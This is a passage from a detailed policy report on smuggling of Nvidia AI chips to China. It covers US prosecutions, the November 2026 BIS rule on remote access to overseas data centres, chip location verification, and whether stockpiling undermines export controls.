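Much larger figures appeared in November 2026. One outlet wrote that China had 1.5 million smuggled chips. That figure probably comes from Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis. According to Asianet Newsable, he said in a video interview that more than 1.5 gigawatts of chips were in China in violation of US law.

The number of chips that 1.5 gigawatts can run depends on how much power each chip needs. A B200 is rated at about 1 kilowatt, which would give 1.5 million chips. The larger-sounding figure could have come from that calculation, or someone may have confused the units. The calculation leaves out the power used by the rest of the server. With its share of the server included, an H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts and a B200 about 1.8, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about 1.2 million H100s or 840,000 B200s, and fewer if the 1.5 gigawatts also covers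 cooling.

This equals the computing power of 1.2 million to 2 million H100s. Patel's figure is therefore near or above the top of Epoch's range, though it also covers most of 2026. SemiAnalysis follows the chip industry closely, but a remark in an interview deserves less weight than an estimate with a published method.

Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (October 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors. According to Bloomberg, US officials now believe smugglers have delivered at least that many.

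### What US prosecutors have charged

Until November 2026, a buyer in Malaysia or Thailand could generally import advanced Nvidia chips without a US licence if it had no Chinese parent company. So the alleged crime in the main federal cases was usually sending the chips on to China and lying about who would use them.

| Case | Conduct alleged or admitted | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, New York | $2.5 billion of servers bought in 2024 and 2025; at least $510 million sent to China in a few weeks | Three charged in March 2026; one has pleaded guilty |
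| Earthmade Computer, California | $300 million of servers | Owner arrested in October 2026 |
| Orders for Thailand, Georgia | $170 million order in 2023, not completed | Three charged in March 2026 |
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s exported or nearly exported | Company and owner pleaded guilty in October 2025; two others charged |
| ALX Solutions, California | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Two arrested in August 2025 |
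| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s stopped | Four charged in November 2025 |

The Supermicro case is by far the largest. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names the defendants as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that the three directed a company in South-East Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers and gave Supermicro false records naming that company as the user.

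Engadget identifies the buyer, which prosecutors did not name, as OBON, a Bangkok company. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Supermicro is not a defendant.

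The $510 million covers only the period from late April to mid-May 2025, though press accounts sometimes treat it as the total that reached China. Prosecutors also allege that most of the servers the company ordered went to China, which would mean at least $1.25 billion. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, included the $510 million in a sum of about $974 million for four cases. That sum is a poor guide to the size of the trade because it relies on this partial figure and adds the value of chips in three of the cases to the payments received in the Florida case.

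Those few weeks in 2025 began soon after the US government stopped sales of the H20 and ended around 15 May, when exporters would have started needing licences under the AI Diffusion Rule to supply countries such as Thailand. The defendants may have been rushing to beat that date, in which case smugglers respond to deadlines much as lawful buyers do. The H20 ban could also explain the timing, since it increased demand for smuggled chips.

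At the average price and performance in Epoch's case list, $510 million of servers would provide about 29,000 H100 equivalents. Nvidia's lawful H20 sales to Chinese buyers between late January and 9 April 2025 provided about 57,000 to 69,000 H100 equivalents, measured by computing speed, and the buyers paid nine times as much in total. If the allegation is true, one group delivered nearly half as much computing power as those sales did, in about three weeks rather than more than two months.

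The Texas case shows that the value in a charge can overstate what reached China. Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Authorities seized more than $50 million of processors in the wider investigation. Epoch counts only 1,776 chips from the case as having reached China, worth about $44 million at $25,000 each.

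Prosecutors usually file charges long after the alleged smuggling begins. The Supermicro conspiracy allegedly began around October 2023, and the indictment followed in March 2026. The Georgia case reached court more than two years after the $170 million order. In that time, a company that receives smuggled processors could have trained several models on them.

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, in transactions worth $390 million. Epoch's list includes two entries, for $140 million and $250 million, that add up to the same amount.

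### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI processors, accounts for more than a third of the computing power in Epoch's list of allegations. US authorities are investigating it for possible export control violations, which it contests. It does not appear to be the buyer in the Supermicro case.

The suspicion about Megaspeed rests largely on a difference between two counts that Bloomberg reported. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 processors, most of them probably B200s.

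This difference doesn't prove that anyone sent the chips to China. Some could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not count, and Megaspeed could have sold some lawfully to other companies in the region. Epoch AI therefore lets the number diverted fall as low as zero in its model. An investigator could settle the matter by tracing serial numbers, which the public can't do.

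Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, bought about $2 billion of Nvidia processors. In October 2025, The New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether the company had helped Chinese firms evade export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips were diverted.

### Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries

Some Chinese companies bought advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, kept them there and used them remotely. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that these purchases need a licence.

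The October 2023 rule already required a licence for sales of controlled chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, although Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) presents this restriction as new. Doubt about the requirement arose in May 2025, when BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had rewritten the licence requirements for these chips. Some companies seem to have concluded that the older requirement had lapsed too. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, blamed BIS for failing to enforce its rules.

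It is therefore unclear how many of the purchases were lawful. If the 2023 requirement remained in force throughout, the sellers broke it and the guidance only restated the law. But a seller could reasonably argue that BIS left the law unclear for a year. BIS would have avoided this by stating in May 2025 which requirements still applied.

The number of chips is just as uncertain. A single unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that it was probably in the hundreds of thousands. If so, subsidiaries may have obtained about as many chips as smugglers did. Epoch's estimate excludes the subsidiaries' chips because it covers only chips that entered China.

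Chinese-owned companies in the United States can generally buy controlled chips without a licence, because a sale within the country is not an export. CBS News found that some of these companies had obtained advanced Nvidia chips and then leased or sold them to firms in South-East Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Moving the chips abroad is an export and may need a licence, depending on the destination and the buyer.

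The suspended Affiliates Rule, which covers firms at least half-owned by listed companies, addresses a different gap because it applies to many goods besides AI chips. For example, if a Chinese server maker on the Entity List owns 60% of a Malaysian firm, the suspension lets that firm buy ordinary American networking parts that its parent can't. The firm still needs a licence for an advanced AI chip because its ultimate parent is Chinese.

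The Affiliates Rule applied for six weeks, from 29 September to 9 November 2025, and never covered affiliates in the United States. ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird, Was It a Plane?* (2025) pointed out that the notice suspending the rule seemed to leave a few provisions in force, including one on sellers who cannot establish who owns a customer. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, which gives the affiliates the rule had covered 14 months to buy, and anything they import before it returns will be lawful stock.

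### Inspections and warning signs

BIS checks some buyers in person to confirm that goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas after the real servers had gone to China. Supermicro's own staff audited the buyer in August 2025, and the defendants allegedly later used some of the same replicas to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection, so the replicas may not have fooled the officials.

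Inspectors could detect replicas by choosing servers at random and having the operator switch them on. A lack of inspectors is harder to make up for. According to CNAS, BIS spent about $55 million a year on export enforcement, while smugglers made an estimated $140 million in profit from three reported deals. CNAS supported the White House's request to raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to $313 million.

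Inspections are of little use against chips bought before a ban. BIS can inspect a site in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation, and importing chips before the licence requirement took effect was not a violation.

Sellers can often see more than BIS can. US rules require them to resolve warning signs before shipping, and this apparently worked in the Georgia case. The server company noticed that an email about the Thai order included someone from a Chinese company but nobody from the Thai one. The chipmaker then tried but failed to confirm who would use the processors in Thailand. The sale fell through, even though the buyer had already paid more than $20 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. A second order, for 500 servers, also failed.

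US officials think Nvidia should have been equally suspicious of OBON, because OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity its servers would need. That figure is plausible, since Epoch estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 processors, half of them B200s, and together they would need about 120 megawatts. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres operating.

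Nvidia replied that a new company's growth plan in a friendly country is "not a 'red flag' to be feared", and that such companies use servers as security to raise money for data centres. Nobody has accused Nvidia of helping smugglers. Nvidia's argument has some merit, because companies do order processors before their buildings are ready, especially if they expect export controls. But an order this large justified asking the buyer for a lease or a power contract.

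Lawful stockpiling makes oversized orders a less reliable warning sign, because a company storing processors ahead of a deadline will order more than its data centres can hold, just as a company sending them to China will.

### Fines, prison and the Entity List

In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips, far less than the 20-year maximum (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

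In theory, fines should be a stronger deterrent. BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction. One broker on Epoch's list reportedly bought 4,800 H100s for $180 million and sold them for $230 million, a gross profit of $50 million. Based on the sale price, the maximum fine would be $460 million, so with an 11% chance of paying it, the expected fine would exceed the profit. But BIS has to collect the money, and many of the companies in these cases had few assets. A US attorney said Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources".

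Large fines therefore work best against established companies. In 2023 the American disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion of drives without licences after the August 2020 rule. A fine of that size gives other suppliers a reason to stop selling on the compliance date, when a buyer's stockpile becomes most valuable.

BIS can also put an intermediary on the Entity List, as it did with Sophgo after TSMC's dies were found in Huawei's processors. Investigators have to identify a company before BIS can list it, and while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, a listing doesn't automatically cover the company's subsidiaries. BIS listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in March 2023 but didn't add six of its subsidiaries until two years later.

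None of these penalties takes away chips that a company bought lawfully before a ban. A Chinese cloud company that bought A800s in 2023 can keep running them even if BIS lists the company in 2027, though the listing may make the chips harder to repair.

### Rewards for informants

Employees and business partners may know about a diversion long before BIS does. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected because of their information. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill then went to the House of Representatives.

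CNAS had recommended a scheme like this, modelled on one run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. The commission has paid informants more than $2.2 billion since 2011. Its awards are also 10% to 30% of the penalties, so the informants' reports must have led to penalties of between $7 billion and $22 billion.

The chip scheme would have the same weakness as fines. An informant who helped BIS collect $300 million from a large supplier would receive $30 million to $90 million, while one who exposed a company with no assets might receive nothing. Congress could fix this by paying a minimum reward from general funds.

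Informants could be especially useful where newly smuggled chips can be mistaken for stock bought before the controls. An outsider can't easily tell when an A100 reached China, but the employee who unpacked it may know. Informants could also report chips that a company bought lawfully before a ban and later sold without the required licence.

### Checking where a chip is

Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export rules provide no technical means of finding out where a chip is or who is using it after it leaves the seller. Location verification would provide one. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip replies using a secret key that only it holds, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

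Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, could not reply in less than 26 milliseconds. Slow equipment can make a chip seem further away than it is, but it can seem closer only if someone extracts its key. The method can therefore show that a chip is still near Singapore, though not exactly where it is.

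Companies have disagreed in public about whether tracking chips is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that overseas companies renting out its processors would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the processors' location for US government audits. This largely settles whether tracking is feasible for new chips whose owners cooperate, but it is less clear how well the software would work if an owner were determined to deceive it.

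The main US bill is the Chip Security Act. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders approved its inclusion in the annual defence bill in early December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, so the measure will probably become law, but it had not by 5 December.

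The act may be weaker than its supporters suggest. The committee's version would let the Commerce Department choose between location signals and other methods, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic inspections need not be random, which gives an operator time to prepare. The Supermicro allegations support that objection. If Commerce settles for audits announced in advance, the act will add little to the checks that have already failed.

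The committee's version also gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement, which would then apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The requirement would not cover chips already in a Chinese data centre, and those imported before a ban would be lawful wherever they were. The delay could also start a rush. If the act becomes law in December 2026 and Commerce takes the full year, smugglers will have until December 2027 to buy chips that don't have to report their location.

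## The rush to rent computing power and the US rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could use Nvidia's best processors through remote access, running its work over a network on chips in another company's data centre. It did not have to take possession of the chips or smuggle them into China. Engineers in Beijing could, for example, use chips in Malaysia.

Renting was also much cheaper than buying on the grey market. In October 2026 a rack of B300 processors sold for about $2.8 million in China and $600,000 elsewhere, according to Financial Times figures cited by Tom's Hardware. To recover the purchase price over four years, an owner would have to charge $700,000 a year in China and $150,000 in Malaysia, before electricity and other running costs.

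### Why Chinese companies could rent chips

BIS, which regulates exports, held for years that renting out computing power was not an export. It gave this opinion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider keeps the machine and sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

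The October 2023 chip rule made the position less clear. It required a licence worldwide for chips sent "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but BIS did not say whether this included chips that a Malaysian company bought to rent to a Chinese one. Data-centre companies acted as if it did not, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

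Rented chips abroad provided about a fifth of China's AI computing power by November 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026). The Institute for Progress had forecast that the share would reach 24% by the end of 2026 and 31% by the end of 2027, as UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reported. These estimates are rough. ChinaTalk's estimate in April, before it rebuilt its model, was more than a third.

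Rented chips matter more for training advanced models because they are in larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips. Counting only clusters big enough for that work, ChinaTalk estimates that China rented the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s, about a third of its total. That is nearly twice Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

About 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A regulator who wants to stop the renting therefore has far fewer companies to watch than one trying to catch smugglers.

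### Signs that renting would end

In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate access to restricted technology through the cloud. The Senate had still not voted on it by November, but the size of the House majority gave Chinese companies reason to think the gap in the controls might not last. In August the press reported that BIS was reviewing the rental of computing power.

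Some American companies then pulled back on their own. Oracle had reportedly agreed to lease Tencent 100,000 processors in South-East Asia for five years. It cancelled the deal in early November after US officials raised concerns, according to ChinaTalk.

Chinese companies expected Washington to act, and in November 2026 The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that a rule was nearly ready. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over chip exports, has denied diverting chips illegally.

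### What Chinese companies tried to reserve

Companies can't stockpile computing time, because processor time that goes unused today can't be used later. A company that fears losing access can only lease future capacity and hope that the provider can still honour the lease.

On 12 November Reuters reported that Chinese companies were trying to secure Nvidia chip capacity abroad. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to do so, and other firms had asked data-centre operators about reservations. Smaller AI labs were considering approaching large providers in South-East Asia. The report, carried in Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), relied on three unnamed people and described enquiries and discussions, not signed contracts. The companies had only a week before the rule took effect, and nobody has published a figure for how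 much capacity they secured.

Companies renting out computing power were already asking Chinese customers to bear more of the risk. One source said Moonshot, a Chinese AI lab, had received a proposal to pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer would. Moonshot had also been discussing clusters of 8,000 or more Nvidia Blackwell processors in Europe to run its finished models.

Two of Reuters' sources said that traders in China had also begun to stockpile restricted Nvidia chips. They were trying to buy before a crackdown on smuggling, since importing the chips without a licence was already illegal under US law. Khaleej Times gives no quantities for this trade either.

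Grey-market prices had risen steeply before the scandal. A trader who bought a B300 server in China for about $1 million in April 2026 and sold it in October would have nearly tripled their money, so traders had a strong reason to hold stock even without news of a new rule. The November scare therefore can't explain the rise to $2.8 million, though it may have helped keep the price there.

### Nvidia's limits on its partners

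Nvidia caused some of the scarcity. The Financial Times reported that the company had told cloud providers that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese customers. Nvidia gave the instruction verbally through its sales and regional teams and had neither confirmed nor denied it publicly. The limit applied worldwide but only to new deals, so Chinese companies could keep existing leases.

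Nvidia also cut its list of approved buyers in Asia by more than half. South-East Asian providers that wanted to become official Nvidia cloud partners had to install Fleet Intelligence, the tracking software that Nvidia later required more widely.

The 51% rule was awkward for data centres built around Chinese demand. An operator that wanted to rent 4,900 more processors to Chinese firms had to find other customers for 5,100, and one Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that there were too few outside the United States. An operator could also meet the limit by building less. The limit would let Nvidia answer some criticism in Congress at little cost, because the company could sell the chips elsewhere.

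Nvidia's policy limits Chinese companies' share of a data centre's computing power, whereas the government's rule limits the amount they receive, so following the policy did not prepare operators for the rule. A data centre with 10,000 B300s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies under Nvidia's policy, about 22 times the amount at which the new licence requirement begins.

### How the rule took effect

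| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2026 | BIS announces the rule |
| 16 November | BIS files the full text for public inspection |
| 19 November | The rule appears in the Federal Register and takes effect |
| 19 December | The 30 days for goods already in transit end |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | The 90 days for data centres already serving Chinese companies end |

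BIS took the unusual step of describing the rule in its press release as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS (2026)). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write (Stan (2026), *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Lawyers at WilmerHale took the wording as a sign that the agencies had disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

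Under the main requirement, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced processors, or servers containing them, to any data centre abroad if it knows that the centre provides computing power of more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places. There are no licence exceptions, and BIS reviews each application case by case.

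Dividing the threshold by a processor's TPP gives the equivalent number of chips. The table uses the estimates in the National Law Review's guide. The H100 figure uses the chip's 8-bit speed, which gives almost the same TPP as the 16-bit speed.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
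| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The new limit is low. Including their share of the servers, 758 H100s need about one megawatt of power, while BIS guidance of May 2025 told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer have 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. The H800s that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model amount to 2.7 times the limit. A Chinese university group could still rent a few hundred H100s from a small provider, but a company training a competitive model could not stay below the limit.

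BIS also tried to stop operators from splitting the work between buildings. It adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", which share workloads as one system, even if they are connected only digitally. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the total as including all the restricted customers at a site. Four Chinese firms renting 200 H100s each, well below the limit, would therefore together put an operator over it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies to comment on how the total should be calculated.

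Suppliers have to check their customers' customers. A server maker must get the data centre's own screening records, including whether Chinese owners control any of its tenants directly or indirectly. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. The requirement still applies if a Singapore company rents the chips and uses them to train models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

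The rule has two notable gaps. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there were never exported, so a Chinese company could apparently rent computing power in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects the government to change this. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or videos for users. The definition excludes systems that generate new content, and the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS, but the same chips can run both kinds of system. DayOne, which runs two of the three big Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommender systems, so BIS would need a way to tell what each chip was running.

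### Five more countries

Since 19 November, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS named these countries because it saw a higher risk of diversion there, and it can add others. Holland & Knight lists a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved parties.

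Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without this licence if the supplier reports each month what it sent and to whom. But the exemption doesn't cover the separate limit on serving Chinese customers. An American cloud company could import 10,000 processors into Indonesia for American clients, but it would need a licence to rent half of them to Tencent.

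The change makes it harder to smuggle servers through South-East Asia, because an order like the one in the Supermicro case now has to pass a BIS review before it ships.

### The stricter test for foundries

The rule also affects chips that Chinese companies design themselves. In November 2026 it changed who could overcome the presumption that advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips. The presumption itself dates from the foundry rule of January 2025, though some news reports present it as new.

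A Chinese phone company can no longer rely on TSMC or an approved packaging company to confirm that its processor has few enough transistors. BIS has withdrawn that option for designers that are located in, or have owners in, China, a number of other restricted countries or the five new licence destinations. National Law Review explains that these designers generally need BIS approval or authorised status. Holland & Knight notes that companies based in Israel cannot become "authorised" either, so those BIS has not already approved face immediate disruption.

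TSMC responded within a day by halting affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence, and steering Chinese designers towards its older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had also held shipments to some non-Chinese designers while it checked whether they complied. The pause affected chips for phones and cars, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. TSMC has said only that it will follow the rules that apply to it, and The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) noted that it had not confirmed the pause. The Financial Times reported that Samsung was also holding back chips, and that affected customers included ByteDance, Baidu and the phone maker Xiaomi.

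These customers had almost no chance to buy early. The savings clause of November 2026 covers only goods that were already on their way and that arrive within 30 days, whereas the 2020 grace period for Huawei's suppliers also covered chips still in production. A half-finished wafer for a Chinese phone maker therefore has to wait for a licence. BIS will probably allow most phone chips in the end, as ChinaTalk expects, but its reviews have become slow. A phone maker that misses its launch date loses sales even if the licence arrives later.

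### What happened to capacity reserved in advance

Companies that imported H20s before April 2025 could keep using them after the ban, but reserving rented capacity before 19 November 2026 offers no such security, because the rule also applies to chips already installed. If an operator begins to use those chips for a forbidden purpose, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export.

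Suppose a Chinese lab signed a lease on 12 November for 2,000 B200s in Johor. The chips total 72 million TPP, six times the threshold. How much the signing date matters depends on where the chips were and who was using them on 19 November.

| Position on 19 November | What has to happen before the lab can use the chips |
|---|---|
| The lab was already using them | The service can continue, but the operator must get a licence by 17 February 2027 |
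| The chips were installed, but another customer was using them | The operator needs a licence before it switches them to the lab |
| The supplier had not yet shipped them | The supplier needs a licence to send them |

The reservation makes no difference in any of these cases. Only a lab whose service was running before the rule came out gained anything, and without a licence it gained 90 days. In that time, 2,000 B200s provide 4.3 million hours of processor time. DeepSeek reported needing about 2.8 million hours on slower H800s to train V3. Newer models generally need more, but a lab that started early could finish a substantial training run before February.

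The penalty for missing that deadline is surprisingly mild. Under the rule, a data centre that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to an operator that plans to expand or will need replacement servers, but less so to one that has all the chips it wants and expects to earn more from its Chinese tenants than it would lose.

### Does BIS have the authority?

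WilmerHale doubts that the law clearly supports every part of the rule. BIS had told companies for years that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress described as an expansion of the government's powers. It is hard to see why BIS needed the bill if it already had those powers.

The best reply is that the rule mostly controls chips. BIS already controlled goods by their end use, and refusing to send processors to a data centre that serves Chinese labs looks similar. BIS's case is weaker where an operator has already imported the chips lawfully and only wants to continue as before. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

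BIS went further and argued that much of this renting had been illegal since 2023. In its view, the words "for an entity" in the older rule always covered exports for a data centre where a Chinese company remotely used more than 50% of the computing power. It advised violators to report themselves. The National Law Review guide mocked the idea that the ban had been there all along without anyone noticing. The criticism seems fair, given that BIS never withdrew its 2009 opinion. A prosecutor would struggle to show that an operator who relied on that opinion wilfully broke the law, but civil penalties don't require the same proof of intent. An operator with one large Chinese tenant now has to decide whether to report itself, with no assurance about the consequences.

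Because court review of export controls is so limited, the Senate is better placed than the courts to settle the argument, and could settle most of it by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

### Effects by early December

Lenders reacted faster than BIS could process a licence. Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian sites serve ByteDance among others, was seeking a $6.6 billion loan, and some banks delayed it while they made further checks. One bank turned down a $372 million loan for Digital Halo, whose data centre serves Alibaba. Other lenders were reconsidering $480 million for Aolani, which does business with ByteDance, and at least one fund withdrew from a $300 million loan to buy chips that Tencent would use. NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs* reported all four cases, which total almost $7.8 billion.

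By 4 December lenders were increasingly asking borrowers to prove they held US export licences before drawing money to buy chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). Banks can therefore enforce the rule in places where BIS has few inspectors. Analysts at the credit rating company S&P thought lenders would stay cautious even if Washington reversed the rule.

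Chinese AI labs reported trouble within two weeks. Reuters found that Z.AI was behind schedule on its next flagship model, while Moonshot warned that losing overseas capacity could increase the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. The 90-day period had barely begun, so the rule can't have forced existing services to close. Operators may have become cautious early, or the labs may have lost capacity they were counting on for later. Z.AI's delay could also have begun before the rule.

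The largest Chinese companies began to move money to domestic suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering shifting as much as half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*. Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar changes. None of the three had settled on an amount, and they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Executives and analysts quoted in *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) warned that relying on Chinese chips could slow the development of new models.

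More spending won't by itself increase the supply of those chips. SMIC was already struggling to expand, and the foundry restrictions had just made it harder for Chinese designers to use TSMC or Samsung instead. If Tencent spends an extra $2 billion on Huawei's processors in 2027, it may mostly take them from other Chinese buyers or push up their price.

How much computing power China loses will depend on licensing and enforcement. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of rented capacity that the rule stops would set back the growth of China's most useful computing power by slightly more than a month as of the end of 2028. Stopping half of the rented capacity would set it back somewhat more than five months. The model covers only computing power, and Chinese labs could narrow the gap in other ways, such as by training on the output of American AI models.

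BIS expects about a hundred extra licence applications a year and has published no criteria for judging those for data centres. Its recent record suggests that it won't readily approve large Chinese projects. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, nearly as much computing power as China rents in total, and BIS returned every application without action. Enforcement is harder to predict. A week after the rule came out, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, who had resigned over the scandal. ChinaTalk attributes his return to pressure from President Trump and doubts that the Commerce Department will fully apply a rule that other agencies wrote for it.

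## Do stockpiles defeat the controls, and how much warning should a rule give?

When Chinese AI labs lost access to rented processors in November 2026, they still had the chips they had bought before earlier controls. Critics of export controls think such stockpiles help make the policy futile, while supporters think stockpiles only delay its effect. If early buying badly weakens a control, regulators should give little warning, but sudden rules have drawbacks too.

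### The case that controls are futile

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argued that whenever regulators set a new limit, Chinese companies stockpile chips before it applies, chipmakers design a permitted chip just below it, and engineers write software that gets more out of weaker hardware. Lowering the limit starts the cycle again. The paper said that talk of controlling Nvidia's H20 might lead to more stockpiling, and within months Chinese companies were ordering hundreds of thousands of H20s.

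Its main example was Hunyuan-Large, a model that Tencent released in November 2024 and said it had trained on H20s. Gupta and colleagues checked this against Tencent's published code. The code used a communications library that works only with Nvidia processors, a number format that older Nvidia chips don't support, and a way of moving data that Nvidia offers only on data-centre chips. These features ruled out gaming cards and AMD processors but couldn't distinguish an H20 from an A100 or H100, so identifying the chip as an H20 depends on Tencent's statement. Tencent had said it used A100s for an earlier model, which suggests that it wasn't trying to hide its use of restricted chips.

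Tencent got good results from the H20 partly by dividing its model into "experts", only some of which are used for any one piece of text. It also used 16-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic and spread the model's data across many chips. The H20's larger memory also helped: it has 96 gigabytes, compared with 80 on a standard H100.

However, the paper understates how much the weaker chip raised Tencent's costs. It puts the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, but the figure is about 15% for the calculations that dominate training. Matching one H100 takes nearly seven H20s, which would have cost about $80,000 when an H100 cost roughly $25,000. Tencent could still train a good model, but it had to spend about three times as much on processors.

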